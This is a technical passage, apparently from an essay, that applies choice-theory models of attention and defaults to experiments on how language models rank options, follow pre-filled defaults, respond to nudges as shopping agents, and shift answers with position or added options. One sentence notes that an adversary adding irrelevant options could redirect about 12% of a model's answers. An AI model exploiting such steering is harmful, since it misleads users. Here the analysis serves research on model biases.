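Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for a mixture. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity. With two presentation orders, this gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets in total. They read the probability of each answer from the first token, so there was no sampling error.

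In 36 of the 60 sets, a single preference order could explain which violation won each comparison. The favoured violation won every comparison at least 90% of the time in only eight sets. A mixture of orders could reproduce the exact probabilities in 13 sets. When each model's 12 sets were averaged, four of the five models passed the mixture test, although Gemini had not passed it in any individual set.

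The mixture test is very strict when a model is nearly certain. If a beats b 99% of the time and b beats c 99% of the time, at most 2% of the orders can fail to put a above c, so a model that picks a over c 97% of the time fails by one percentage point. A position bias can also make a set fail, and reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. The 47 failures are good evidence against an exact mixture within a single prompt, but weaker evidence against a model with several orders and a position bias.

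### One order can produce a cycle

Chawla and colleagues write that no single ordering could produce the GPT-OSS cycle. One ordering could, if attention is uneven. In the forced-choice version of Manzini and Mariotti's rule, an assistant that notices neither option tries again. If a ranks above b, this gives

$$p(a,\{a,b\})=\frac{\gamma(a)}{1-(1-\gamma(a))(1-\gamma(b))}$$

Suppose the ranking is a, b, c and the attention probabilities are 0.375, 0.5 and 0.9. Then the assistant chooses a over b 54.5% of the time, b over c 52.6%, and c over a 60%. It usually chooses c over a because it often misses a and rarely misses c. Pairwise forced choices cannot identify the ranking, though menus of three could under this rule.

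There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. The bound is derived here from the formula, and is not one of Manzini and Mariotti's results. The odds in the three comparisons are

$$\frac{\gamma(a)}{\gamma(b)(1-\gamma(a))},\qquad \frac{\gamma(b)}{\gamma(c)(1-\gamma(b))},\qquad \frac{\gamma(c)(1-\gamma(a))}{\gamma(a)}$$

for a over b, b over c and c over a. Let r be the smallest of them. The product of all three is 1/(1 − γ(b)), so r³ cannot exceed that, which means that γ(b) is at least 1 − 1/r³. The product of the first and the third is γ(c)/γ(b). Since γ(c) is at most 1, r² cannot exceed 1/γ(b), so γ(b) is at most 1/r². Both limits on γ(b) can hold only if

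$$1-\frac{1}{r^3}\le\frac{1}{r^2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad r^3-r-1\le 0$$

r is therefore at most about 1.325, or a win rate of 57%. An assistant gets close to this limit with attention probabilities of 0.43, 0.57 and almost 1. A cycle in the other direction is impossible, because the product of its three odds is 1 − γ(b), which is less than 1. So one preference order with independent attention cannot produce a cycle in which all three win rates exceed about 57%.

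Several orders with full attention can produce somewhat stronger cycles than independent attention can. An assistant that uses the orders a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b equally often prefers a to b, b to c and c to a two thirds of the time each. No mix of orders can raise all three rates above two thirds, because any single order agrees with at most two of the three comparisons. A cycle whose lowest win rate is between 57% and 67% therefore favours several orders over independent attention, and a cycle whose lowest win rate is above 67% rules out both.

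It isn't clear whether published cycles exceed these limits. Mazeika and colleagues report how often cycles occur, and Chawla and colleagues report an average deficit, but neither measure gives the weakest win rate in a cycle. The wide margin in the GPT-OSS example isn't enough to tell, because the bound applies only to the weakest comparison. If b beats c 90% of the time, the same formulas still allow a cycle, but the weaker of the other two win rates can be at most 51.3%. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities for all 60 sets, so anyone could calculate whether their cycles exceed the limits.

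A strong cycle found by searching needs to be measured again on fresh answers, because fifty items form 19,600 trios and the strongest cycle among so many will usually look stronger than it is. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1,700 answers per comparison to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from 57%. Each pair of items should appear equally often in both orders, since a position bias can produce cycles far above either limit.

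### Inattention and mood produce the same choices

A weak cycle fits both explanations because one preference order with independent attention is also a mixture of orders. In forced choice, we can imagine the assistant looking over the options in rounds until it notices at least one. We can then rank all the options by the round in which it would first notice each one, using its real preferences to break ties. From any menu, the assistant picks the option that ranks highest. This ranking changes from answer to answer, so the choices follow a random utility model.

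In the cycle above, the most common of these rankings, b, c, a, comes up 31% of the time. The assistant's only real preference order, a, b, c, comes up 20% of the time. All six rankings occur, and the effective number of rankings is about five. A mixture fitted to these choices might contain fewer orders, because three win rates cannot determine six weights, but it could not show that the assistant has only one.

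Manzini and Mariotti make the same point about their rule with a default. The probability γ(a) may be the chance that the chooser is "in the mood" for option a, rather than the chance that it notices a. When it is not in the mood for a, it prefers the default. The assistant that notices suppliers a, b and c with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 considers exactly b and c in 28% of its answers. On the other reading, it considers every supplier each time, but in 28% of its answers it ranks b first, then c, then the current supplier, and a last. Both readings predict the same share for every option on every menu, so more answers or more menus cannot distinguish them.

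The removal test therefore recovers a unique ranking only if we already assume inattention. On the mood reading, the recovered order describes only what the assistant prefers among the options it is in the mood for. The difference matters to the company because a reminder about option a would improve the assistant's choices if it overlooks a, but would do nothing if it sometimes has a reason to reject a.

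### Offering a swap

Manzini and Mariotti suggest a way to distinguish the two that uses more than choice frequencies. Suppose a waiter mistakenly brings a diner a dish that ranks higher in the diner's underlying preference order than the one they asked for. The diner will be pleased if they had overlooked that dish on the menu, but annoyed if they had seen it and weren't in the mood for it.

With a language model, an experimenter could replace the diner's reaction with a decision. After the assistant picks b, the experimenter tells it that the order went to supplier a by mistake and asks whether to keep a or switch back to b. The question names both suppliers, so the assistant presumably considers both. The table gives the predicted share of answers in which the assistant keeps a, for the same attention probabilities.

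| Account | Chose b, got a | Chose a, got b |
|---|---|---|
| One order, limited attention | 100% | 0% |
| A mood that lasts | 0% | 0% |
| A mood drawn again for each answer | 30% | 56% |
| Fixed scores with decoding noise | 35% | 65% |

The third row assumes that an assistant that currently favors neither supplier switches back to its original choice. The fourth row uses weights of 30 for a and 56 for b, which reproduce the shares on the full menu.

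Limited attention stands out because it predicts that the assistant will accept one mistake and reverse the other. The last two rows are much harder to tell apart because a mood may not last from one message to the next. When the first answer is a single token, that token is the only trace of the random draw, and the network calculates new scores for the second message. A longer answer may preserve more. If the assistant wrote that reliability mattered most this time, and that text stays in the conversation, the same reason can affect the second decision.

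An assistant might also distort the result by defending its earlier answer or by accepting whatever the user has already done. Either tendency would affect both columns in the same direction, so the experiment needs mistakes both ways. The experimenter should also mention delivery errors that favour neither supplier and say that switching back is free, because otherwise the assistant might keep a only to avoid trouble.

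A large gap between the columns would support limited attention, but would not prove it. The second message lists two suppliers instead of three and describes one as already delivered, and either change could affect how the assistant ranks them. It would help to repeat the test with a first message that asks the assistant to assess every supplier before choosing. If inattention caused the original choice of b, the assistant should then choose b less often, and there should be few mistakes that it welcomes.

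### When preferences and attention both vary

A language model could have several preference orders and also overlook some of the options. Kashaev and Aguiar's model allows both. In it, each answer comes from a preference order and a consideration set, and the two can be related. On occasions when an assistant ranks suppliers mainly by price, for example, it might also tend to consider only cheap ones.

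The model has two restrictions. Attention must be monotonic for each order separately, and each order must come up equally often whatever the menu is, which they call stability. Either restriction alone fits any choices at all, but some choices violate the two together. Their example has four options, and the shares below are percentages, with illustrative numbers in the last row:

| Menu | a | b | c | d |
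|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 100 | 0 | – | – |
| {a, c} | 100 | – | 0 | – |
| {b, d} | – | 100 | – | 0 |
| {a, b, d} | 0 | 100 | – | 0 |
| {a, c, d} | 0 | – | 100 | 0 |
| {b, c, d} | – | 45 | 45 | 10 |

Adding d to {a, b} raises b's share from 0 to 100%. Under monotonic attention, all of those choices of b must come from consideration sets that contain d, so b ranks above d in every order. By the same argument, c ranks above d in every order. The assistant can then pick d from {b, c, d} only when it considers d alone. But it would have to consider d alone at least as often when the menu is {b, d}, and it never picks d from that menu, so no mixture of orders can explain all six rows.

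The model also gives some information about preferences when an added option raises another's share. The online shopper from earlier picks a 50% of the time from three products, but 15% of the time once b is removed. If she has a single preference order, she must rank a above b. If her order can vary, the same calculation applies to each order separately, and the orders that rank a above b must occur at least 35% of the time. Kashaev and Aguiar note that, as with a single order, choices that obey regularity reveal nothing about preferences.

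Data from pairs alone cannot test the model. No two-option menu contains another, so monotonic attention does not restrict the win rates. An assistant that considers one option at a time could produce any win rates, even a cycle in which each option beats the next 90% of the time, with any mixture of orders. The limits of 57% and 67% hold only under independent attention and full attention respectively. The experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, Chawla and colleagues, and Wasson and colleagues all use pairs.

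Testing the model would require menus of different sizes, some of which contain others, but not every possible menu. The test is a linear program that checks whether any set of non-negative probabilities satisfies a list of linear equations. For six options there are about 1.8 million equations and 4.4 million unknowns, but almost all the coefficients are zero, and building the table of coefficients took 74 minutes. The same program can set limits on how an assistant would choose from a menu it has not yet seen, and on how often it would choose better if it considered every option.

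Stability may be the harder assumption to defend for a language model. The assistant might give more weight to quality when the listed suppliers are premium and to price when they are cheap. The mixture of orders would then change with the menu, and the test could reject the model even if attention was monotonic.

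## What choosing the default reveals

Under the independent-attention rule, an assistant keeps the current supplier only when it notices none of the others. How often it keeps this default therefore directly measures its inattention. Manzini and Mariotti call one chooser more attentive than another if it takes the default less often on every menu. They show that this happens exactly when the first chooser has a higher attention probability for every option.

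But an assistant might also keep the current supplier because it prefers that supplier, takes the default as a recommendation or an instruction, or declines to choose. These reasons distort the estimates in different ways, and some cannot be detected in the data.

### A default the assistant likes

Suppose the assistant always considers the current supplier and ranks it below a and b but above c. It still considers a, b and c with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. On the full menu, it picks a 30% of the time and b 56%, as before, but it never picks c, so it keeps the current supplier 14% of the time instead of 7%. When c is the only alternative, it always keeps the current supplier.

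An assistant that never noticed c would produce the same shares as this one on every menu. The square-root formula estimates attention from the default's share in three two-option menus. Here it gives γ(c) = 1 − √(0.70 × 0.20/0.14) = 0, although the true value is 0.5. The estimates for a and b are correct, so the analyst could not use them to detect the error. Manzini and Mariotti's theorem excludes options with a choice probability of zero, but in practice sampling would probably produce a few stray choices of c, and the analyst would conclude that the assistant almost never notices it.

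Raising the price of the current supplier, which is the default, can show whether the assistant overlooks c or has compared it with that supplier and rejected it. If the price rises far enough, an assistant that had ranked c just below the current supplier will start to pick c in 7% of its answers from the full menu. Under the independent-attention rule, the price makes no difference, because the assistant never compares the current supplier with an option it has noticed.

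In people, a default can also affect the choice among the other options. In *Choosing to search*, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay studied people who could accept a default or pay to search further. In their theory, the default is a reference point that raises the value at which a person will stop searching. Their experiments support this, and the effect remained when people could not choose whether to search. If a language model behaved similarly, a better current supplier would change how often the model picked a over b, a change that none of the attention rules allows.

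### A default taken as an instruction

Now suppose that the assistant sometimes takes the default as an instruction. With probability q = 0.2 it keeps the current supplier without comparing anything, and otherwise it follows the independent-attention rule as before. The share of each named supplier shrinks by a fifth, and the default gains what they lose. In percentages:

| Menu | a | b | c | Default |
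|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 24 | 44.8 | 5.6 | 25.6 |
| {a, b} | 24 | 44.8 | – | 31.2 |
| {a, c} | 24 | – | 28 | 48 |
| {b, c} | – | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| {a} | 24 | – | – | 76 |
| {b} | – | 64 | – | 36 |
| {c} | – | – | 40 | 60 |

The removal test still gives the right order. Removing b leaves a at 24%, while removing a raises b from 44.8% to 64%, so a ranks above b. The test also orders the other two pairs correctly.

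The attention estimates are wrong, and the three ways of calculating them give different results. The first takes an option's share when it is alone on the menu, the second uses the square-root formula, and the third measures the proportion by which adding the option cuts the share of one ranked below it. In the third, for example, adding b to {c} cuts c's share from 40% to 8%, a fall of four fifths.

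| Estimate of attention | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Share when alone | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Square-root formula | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Cut in a lower option's share | 0.30 | 0.80 | – |

If attention were independent, all three estimates would agree, so a mismatch is a warning that it may not be. For supplier a, the difference between 0.24 and 0.27 would be easy to miss, because with 1,000 answers per menu it is smaller than its standard error. The mismatch for supplier b is much clearer, since adding b to the menu removes 80% of c's choices, but b is chosen only 64% of the time when offered alone, a gap of almost six standard errors.

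The third estimate is correct because both shares it compares have shrunk by the same factor, which cancels. This also makes q measurable. Since b wins 64% alone when it should win 80%, the assistant must be following the instruction in 1 − 0.64/0.80 = 20% of its answers. Dividing c's 40% by 0.8 then gives the correct attention probability of 0.5.

The odds test fails because it ranks a above b only if adding a leaves b's odds against the default unchanged, and here those odds fall from 1.78 (64 to 36) when b is alone to 1.44 (44.8 to 31.2) when a is also on the menu. Under Brady and Rehbeck's set-weight rule, adding an option can never lower another's odds, so the rule is false. The default shares are also inconsistent with the rule, since the formula that recovers the weights gives the set of all three suppliers a weight of about −0.05, and weights cannot be negative.

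The checks can show that some default choices have a common cause, but not what that cause is, so they don't establish that the assistant was obeying anything. It would produce exactly the same table if it overlooked the entire list in a fifth of its answers and noticed suppliers independently in the rest.

Comparisons between assistants can also be wrong. Suppose a second assistant never follows the default as an instruction but notices a, b and c with probabilities of only 0.25, 0.65 and 0.45. It keeps the current supplier less often than the first on every menu, so it is more attentive by Manzini and Mariotti's definition, even though it notices every supplier less often.

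A good enough rival can outweigh a recommendation but not an instruction. Suppose that in a fifth of its answers the assistant treats the default as advice and ranks the current supplier above b and c but below a. Then a keeps its 30%, while b and c lose a fifth of their shares. The share that a wins alone now matches the cut it makes in b's share, but the corresponding figures for b still differ, at 0.64 and 0.80. A mismatch that appears only for the lower-ranked options suggests that the assistant is weighing the default against its rivals.

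### When following the default depends on the menu

So far q has been the same for every menu. Suppose instead that the assistant follows the default in 20% of its answers with three suppliers on the list and 10% with two. Removing b then raises a's share from 24% to 27%, and removing a raises b's share from 44.8% to 72%. Both shares rise, so the removal test gives no order. The order is still recoverable because b's share grows by a larger factor than a's. Comparing these factors recovers the order whenever q depends only on the number of options.

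It need not be true when q depends on which options are present. Suppose a is a well-known firm, and the assistant is more willing to give up the current supplier when a is bidding. The assistant follows the default in 20% of its answers when all three are on the menu, 10% when b is missing and 44% when a is missing. Removing b now raises a from 24% to 27%, but removing a leaves b at exactly 44.8%, because the assistant follows the default more often, which cancels out b's gain. The removal test wrongly ranks b above a, and collecting more answers from these menus would not correct the error.

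Refusals can depend on the menu in the same way, and one ethically questionable option could be enough to cause them. Suppose the assistant notices c only 5% of the time, but c is under investigation for fraud. Whenever c is listed, the assistant declines to choose in a fifth of its answers. Removing c raises a's share from 24% to 30%. Removing a raises c's share from 0.56% to 0.8%, or from about six answers in 1,000 to eight. Anyone who treated this second increase as no change would conclude that the assistant prefers c to a.

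Refusals are easy to separate from other default choices if the prompt offers distinct answers for them. If an assistant can answer "keep the current supplier", "none of these is acceptable" or "I would rather not choose", the experimenter can count each response separately. These labels may not mean exactly what they seem to, but a single default option would combine all three responses into one count.

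Another solution is to ignore the default choices and use Horan's method, which needs only the odds between the named options. Following the default reduces every named option's share on a menu by the same factor, so these odds don't change. In the example where a's presence matters, the method therefore still gives the order a, b, c and predicts that the assistant overlooks all three suppliers 7% of the time. The observed default share is 25.6%, and the difference implies that q is 0.2.

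This would use default choices better than treating them all as inattention does, but it still assumes that attention to each supplier is independent of attention to the others. If attention to some suppliers is correlated, the excess over 7% would include both the effect of the default and the error in the attention rule.

### Four sentences about a pre-filled number

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of how large q might be in a real model. Seven models played two games in which each of four players makes one decision. In the first, a player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which pays less per token as the group takes more. In the second, a player contributes between 0 and 30 units to a common fund, and everyone loses most of their money if the group's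 total is below 60.

A line at the end of the prompt filled in a number for the player, followed by one of four sentences. The default was therefore a pre-selected option and not a way to choose nothing. The models answered without reasoning first, and the experimenters calculated the probability of each number from the token probabilities. Their main measure, net pull, is the probability of the default number when the line is present minus its probability when there is no such line. A net pull of 0 means that the default made no difference, and 1 means that it moved all the probability. The averages were:

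| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Taking tokens | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| It has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| It is shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four sentences leave the player free to choose another number, but the third had the smallest effect in both games. In the first game, it had the smallest effect for every default number tested.

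Within a single model, the wording could make all the difference. These are the probabilities that some of the models gave to the default in the first game:

| Model and default | Pre-selected | Pre-filled | Shown by default | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3, 26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1, 18 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1, 26 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
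| Qwen 3.5, 26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Llama 3.3 always takes the default of 18 tokens under one wording and never takes it under another. Its tendency to follow the default, q, is therefore close to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a q measured with one wording would not predict its choices under another.

The two default numbers help to separate the explanations. Taking 18 tokens is close to the game's equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own choice, while game theory gives no reason to take 26. Llama 3.3 follows the default when it is 18 but not when it is 26, so it isn't simply following whatever number the prompt contains. GPT-5.1 follows 26 under every wording, and under the "shown by default" sentence it follows 26 much more than 18, which is hard to explain by the merits of the two numbers.

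Attention could explain Llama's behaviour at 18, but not if attention just means that the prompt mentions the number, because all four versions mention it. Llama would have to consider only 18 under most wordings, and consider the other numbers too when invited to select any number. It would then switch away from 18 because, without a default, it favours taking nothing among the numbers tested. The results also fit an explanation in which Llama treats three of the sentences as instructions and the fourth as permission. Montero-Porras and colleagues say that their design doesn't identify the mechanism.

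They also conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model, but their averages don't support that. In the contribution game, the average net pull across the four wordings ranges from 0 for Gemma 4 to about 0.63 for GPT-5.4 mini, a much wider range than between wordings. In the other game the two ranges are closer, at about 0.32 to 0.77 between models and 0.42 to 0.70 between wordings. Wording and model both matter a lot, and they interact. For example, GPT-5.4 followed defaults often when taking tokens and hardly ever when contributing, while Llama 3.3 followed them more often when contributing.

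Two of their other findings may be partly arithmetic. Defaults had a larger net pull when they conflicted with the model's own favourite number than when they matched it (0.59 against 0.25 in the first game), and a smaller one when the model had only three numbers to choose from instead of 31. If a model follows the default with probability q and otherwise chooses as it would have done anyway, then

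$$\text{net pull}=q\,(1-p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the default number without the line. With q at 0.6, the net pull is 0.54 for a number that the model would have picked 10% of the time and 0.18 for one it would have picked 70% of the time. A favourite has less room to gain, and so, usually, does a number on a short menu. Dividing net pull by 1 − $p_0$ would show whether q itself changes.

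### When accepting the default is a good idea

In these games, the player sees the whole problem at once. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) instead uses a task in which the player chooses between baskets of prizes whose contents start out hidden in a table, and loses two points for each cell revealed. In half of the trials, the player can accept a default basket at the start or decline it and play as usual. The default is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of how much each type of prize is worth.

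People chose this basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 34% to 99%. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose the default every time. The stronger reasoning models among the fourteen, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

Choosing the default 100% of the time can be a sensible strategy, because the default is usually a good basket and accepting it saves the cost of looking. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the four models that always took the default earned 179.5 points on average, compared with 174.9 for people and 183.6 for the best possible strategy across the task. A player who understood how the experimenters had picked the default could reasonably accept it without looking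 at anything else. The independent-attention rule would treat the same behaviour as complete inattention. These models did ignore the other baskets, but they may have had a good reason to.

The earlier version also reports that models accepted the default about as readily when it was the best basket as when it wasn't. People did too. This isn't surprising, since the player has to accept or decline before revealing any cells.

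Responses to suggestions are better evidence that models follow cues regardless of their value. In another part of the experiment, Cherep and colleagues suggested a basket at random and revealed one of its best cells for free. People took 35% of the suggestions that came at the start of a trial, and most of the non-reasoning models took significantly more. Most models also earned less than people in these trials. Cherep and colleagues link this to a broader tendency of models to treat signals in their context as instructions, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

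Gemini 1.5 Pro's behaviour doesn't fit simple obedience. According to Cherep and colleagues, it always declined the default at the start unless its prompt included examples of human play. Yet it ended up with the default basket in about 90% of the trials that offered one, so it must often have turned the basket down and then picked it from the table. A model that took the offer as an instruction would have accepted it, so the offer probably drew the model's attention to that basket or made the basket seem better. An experimenter who counted only acceptances would have concluded that defaults had no effect on this model, or a negative one.

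More reasoning weakened the effect of the default. GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning. With medium reasoning, it chose the default less often than people did, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For GPT-5, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium cost about 100 times as much. A company that reduces reasoning to save money may also change how often its assistant keeps the current supplier.

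### A ticked box in an online shop

The experiment most similar to the order form with a ticked supplier is in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters sent 3,600 agents, built from six models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online grocery shop. The agents used the website through a browser and bought one of two products in each of six categories. For a third of the agents, the shop had already selected one product in each pair. The experimenters varied which product this was, so that the agents would buy it half the time if the default had no effect.

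Agents kept the selected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and about 86% with a high level of reasoning, but the change varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 84% to 48%, so the default had no visible effect on it with reasoning. GPT-5.4 fell from 84% to 73%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the selected product almost every time with or without reasoning.

Another third of the agents saw one product in each pair labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. They chose that product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Halimeh and colleagues interpret the contrast in terms of two modes of human thought, an automatic one that defaults influence and a reflective one that responds to social information. A simpler possible explanation is that a satisfaction rating is evidence about quality and a tick mostly isn't, so an agent that thinks harder about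 which product is better should rely more on the rating and less on the tick.

These figures don't show why an agent keeps the default, because two different kinds of agent would make the same choices at the same rates. The first obeys the tick with probability q and otherwise picks the product it prefers, which is the ticked one half of the time. Keeping the default 92% of the time then requires q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.92, so q is 0.84. The second never obeys the tick, but always considers the ticked product and notices the other one with probability γ. It switches only if it notices the other product and prefers it, so it keeps the ticked one with probability 1 − γ/2. A 92% rate then requires a γ of 0.16, which means the agent overlooks the alternative 84% of the time.

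An agent that has no preference in 84% of the pairs would also keep the ticked product in those pairs, because it has no reason to change it. Such an agent isn't obeying the tick or overlooking the alternative, and its choices don't make the customer worse off. The agents who saw no tick could help to rule this out. If nearly all of them bought the same tomatoes, then the agents who kept the other tomatoes when those were ticked weren't indifferent. The pooled 50% can't show whether agents were indifferent, because varying the target product gives 50% whether they have strong preferences or none.

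Purchase records alone cannot show whether agents keep the ticked product out of obedience or inattention. The browser software logs the reasons agents give for each decision, so one could check how often an agent that kept the ticked product had mentioned the other one. One could also ask agents to describe both products before they choose. Agents that had been overlooking the alternative should then switch whenever they like it better. If agents still kept the ticked product 92% of the time, the estimated γ of 0.16 would not measure attention.

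## Whether attention stays the same when the menu changes

The removal test ranks supplier a above b because b's share rises from 56% to 80% when a is removed from the menu, while a's share doesn't change when b is removed. The menus come from different prompts, and the test assumes the assistant notices b 80% of the time in both. If attention can change with the menu, the rise in b's share may have nothing to do with a's rank.

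Manzini and Mariotti prove that the whole inference depends on this assumption. Suppose each option has a separate attention probability in every menu, written δ(a, A), and the rest of their rule stays as it was, so the assistant still notices each option independently within a menu. Then every ranking fits every set of choice probabilities, provided that no option and no default has a share of zero. The attention probabilities that achieve this are

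$$\delta(a,A)=\frac{p(a,A)}{1-\sum_{b\in A,\;b\succ a}p(b,A)}$$

The denominator is the share of answers in which the assistant picks nothing ranked above a, and δ is the fraction of those answers in which it picks a. For any ranking, applying these fractions from the top option down reproduces each option's share and leaves the rest for the default.

Two suppliers are enough to show it. The assistant picks a 30% of the time and b 56% from {a, b}, and it picks them 30% and 80% of the time when each is alone on the menu. Both of these rankings fit:

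| Ranking | Attention to a, alone | Attention to a, with b | Attention to b, alone | Attention to b, with a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| b first | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the presence of b more than doubles the chance that the assistant notices a. The choices don't rule this out, though it may seem far-fetched. Manzini and Mariotti write that they found it hard to say in advance which limits on such changes would be appropriate. They defend fixed attention partly with studies of brand choice, which suggest that the chances of considering different brands are at most weakly related. Those studies are about people, and a language model processes a menu differently.

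### What else changes in the prompt

Suppose the prompt lists suppliers a, b and c under the letters A, B and C, and the company deletes b. Supplier c moves from third place to second, and its letter changes from C to B. In a shop, the other brands usually stay where they were when one sells out. The prompt also gets shorter, and b's description no longer comes before c. The network computes its logits from the whole prompt, so any of these changes could affect c's share.

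Letters and positions can have large effects even in recent models. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) gave vision-language models pictures of shelves with 12 products labelled A to L. To separate the two effects, they moved every product through every position and varied the order of the letters. Compared with an average letter in the same position, the letter A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 for GPT-6 Luna. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top multiplied its odds by between 1.9 and 3.3, compared with about 1.1 for people.

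In text prompts, an option's position seems to matter more than its letter. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked two open-weight models multiple-choice questions and changed either the letters or the positions of the options. When only the letters changed, Gemma 4 12B changed 9.1% of its answers and Qwen3-8B changed 14.0%. When the options moved but kept their letters, the models changed 12.0% and 22.7% of their answers, respectively.

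The shopping experiments in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* put the same eight products in random positions on a grid of two rows and four columns. According to the fitted model, a product that Claude Sonnet 4 buys 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would sell about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Adding an instruction to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. It cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row by about a third, but strengthened its preference for the third column. The position effects also appeared when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. All three models are now more than a year old. The experiments never removed a product from the menu, so they can't show how attention responds to a removal, but they do show how much a product could gain by moving up to fill a gap.

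A fixed list order can produce a false ranking that passes every check. Suppose the assistant never compares the suppliers. It reads down the list, accepts a with probability 0.3, b with 0.8 and c with 0.5, stops at the first one it accepts, and keeps the current supplier if it accepts none. It picks b only when it rejects a and accepts b, so its choice shares match those of independent attention on all seven menus. The removal test then gives the list order, a, b, c, as the ranking, and would give c, b, a if the list were reversed. Tests on a language model should therefore use at least two list orders.

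### How far an added option moves the odds

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran the most careful test of how an extra option affects a model's choices. They studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. Most of the questions asked what a customer's message was about.

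For each message, they measured the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one. They then added a third label and measured the same odds again, with the first two labels in both orders. Because Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, they ran each set of options twice and subtracted the variation due to chance. They used the 647 messages for which the first two labels had each received at least 5% probability in an earlier run with the full list.

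Every kind of added label changed the odds. In the two main data sets, the typical shift (the root mean square over messages) was 0.20 to 0.52 nats. A nat is one unit of log odds, so these shifts multiply or divide the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Run-to-run variation alone was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. Even an unrelated news topic shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, although Jev gave that topic a probability of at most 0.1%. A paraphrase of the wrong label caused the largest shifts.

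The shifts grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, they reached 0.68 nats at 32 options and 1.02 at 255. The label names don't seem to be the cause, because the effect was at least as large when Rajput and colleagues replaced them with generic names such as "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description.

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) found a similar dependence in Laya, a small open model of the same type. They used nested menus, where each longer list contained all the shorter ones. Each doubling of the list raised the log odds of the correct option over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. In Jev, by contrast, long lists of unrelated padding lowered the odds of the correct label. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, independence of irrelevant alternatives was also among the models' weakest points.

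Teng and colleagues measured how such shifts affect the final answer. After they had trained Gemma and Qwen on the task with shuffled options, adding one irrelevant option still moved 3.3% of Gemma's answers and 2.7% of Qwen's from one original option to another. An adversary who could choose from ten irrelevant options could redirect about 12% of each model's answers.

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) gives an older example, in which an answer is removed instead of added. Johnson adapted questions from the World Values Survey for Google's 2022 language models, including one that asked how important family is. With four possible answers, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing "not at all important", which had attracted little probability, might change these figures to 75% and 15%. Johnson reports that the models repeatedly behaved this way,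 but the use of "might" in the example suggests the figures are an illustration, not a single measurement.

### Which failures count against the consideration models

These results refute fixed scores, but the consideration models also predict that adding an option can change the odds between two others. Manzini and Mariotti show this with the two buses. Suppose a commuter notices each bus half the time, doesn't care about its colour, and prefers the train. Adding a red bus then lowers the odds of the blue bus over the train by a quarter. If the commuter prefers buses, adding the red bus raises those odds by half. Both results are consistent with independent attention, so a change in the odds is not evidence against it.

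Other patterns are. The table lists what can happen when one option leaves a menu that has a default:

| Observation | Independent attention | Set-weight rule |
|---|---|---|
| The odds between two other options change | Possible if the removed option ranks between them | Possible |
| Two options each raise the other's share by leaving | Impossible | Possible |
| Another option's share falls | Impossible | Possible |
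| The default's share grows by a factor that depends on the rest of the menu | Impossible | Possible |
| Two options each change the other's odds against the default | Impossible | Impossible |
| The default's share falls | Impossible | Impossible |

None of the experiments on added and removed options offered a default, so the last three rows can't be checked. The second row doesn't help, because in a forced choice the shares must add up to 100% and any two options take answers from each other. That leaves Horan's result that, under independent attention, only the middle one of three options can change the odds between the other two.

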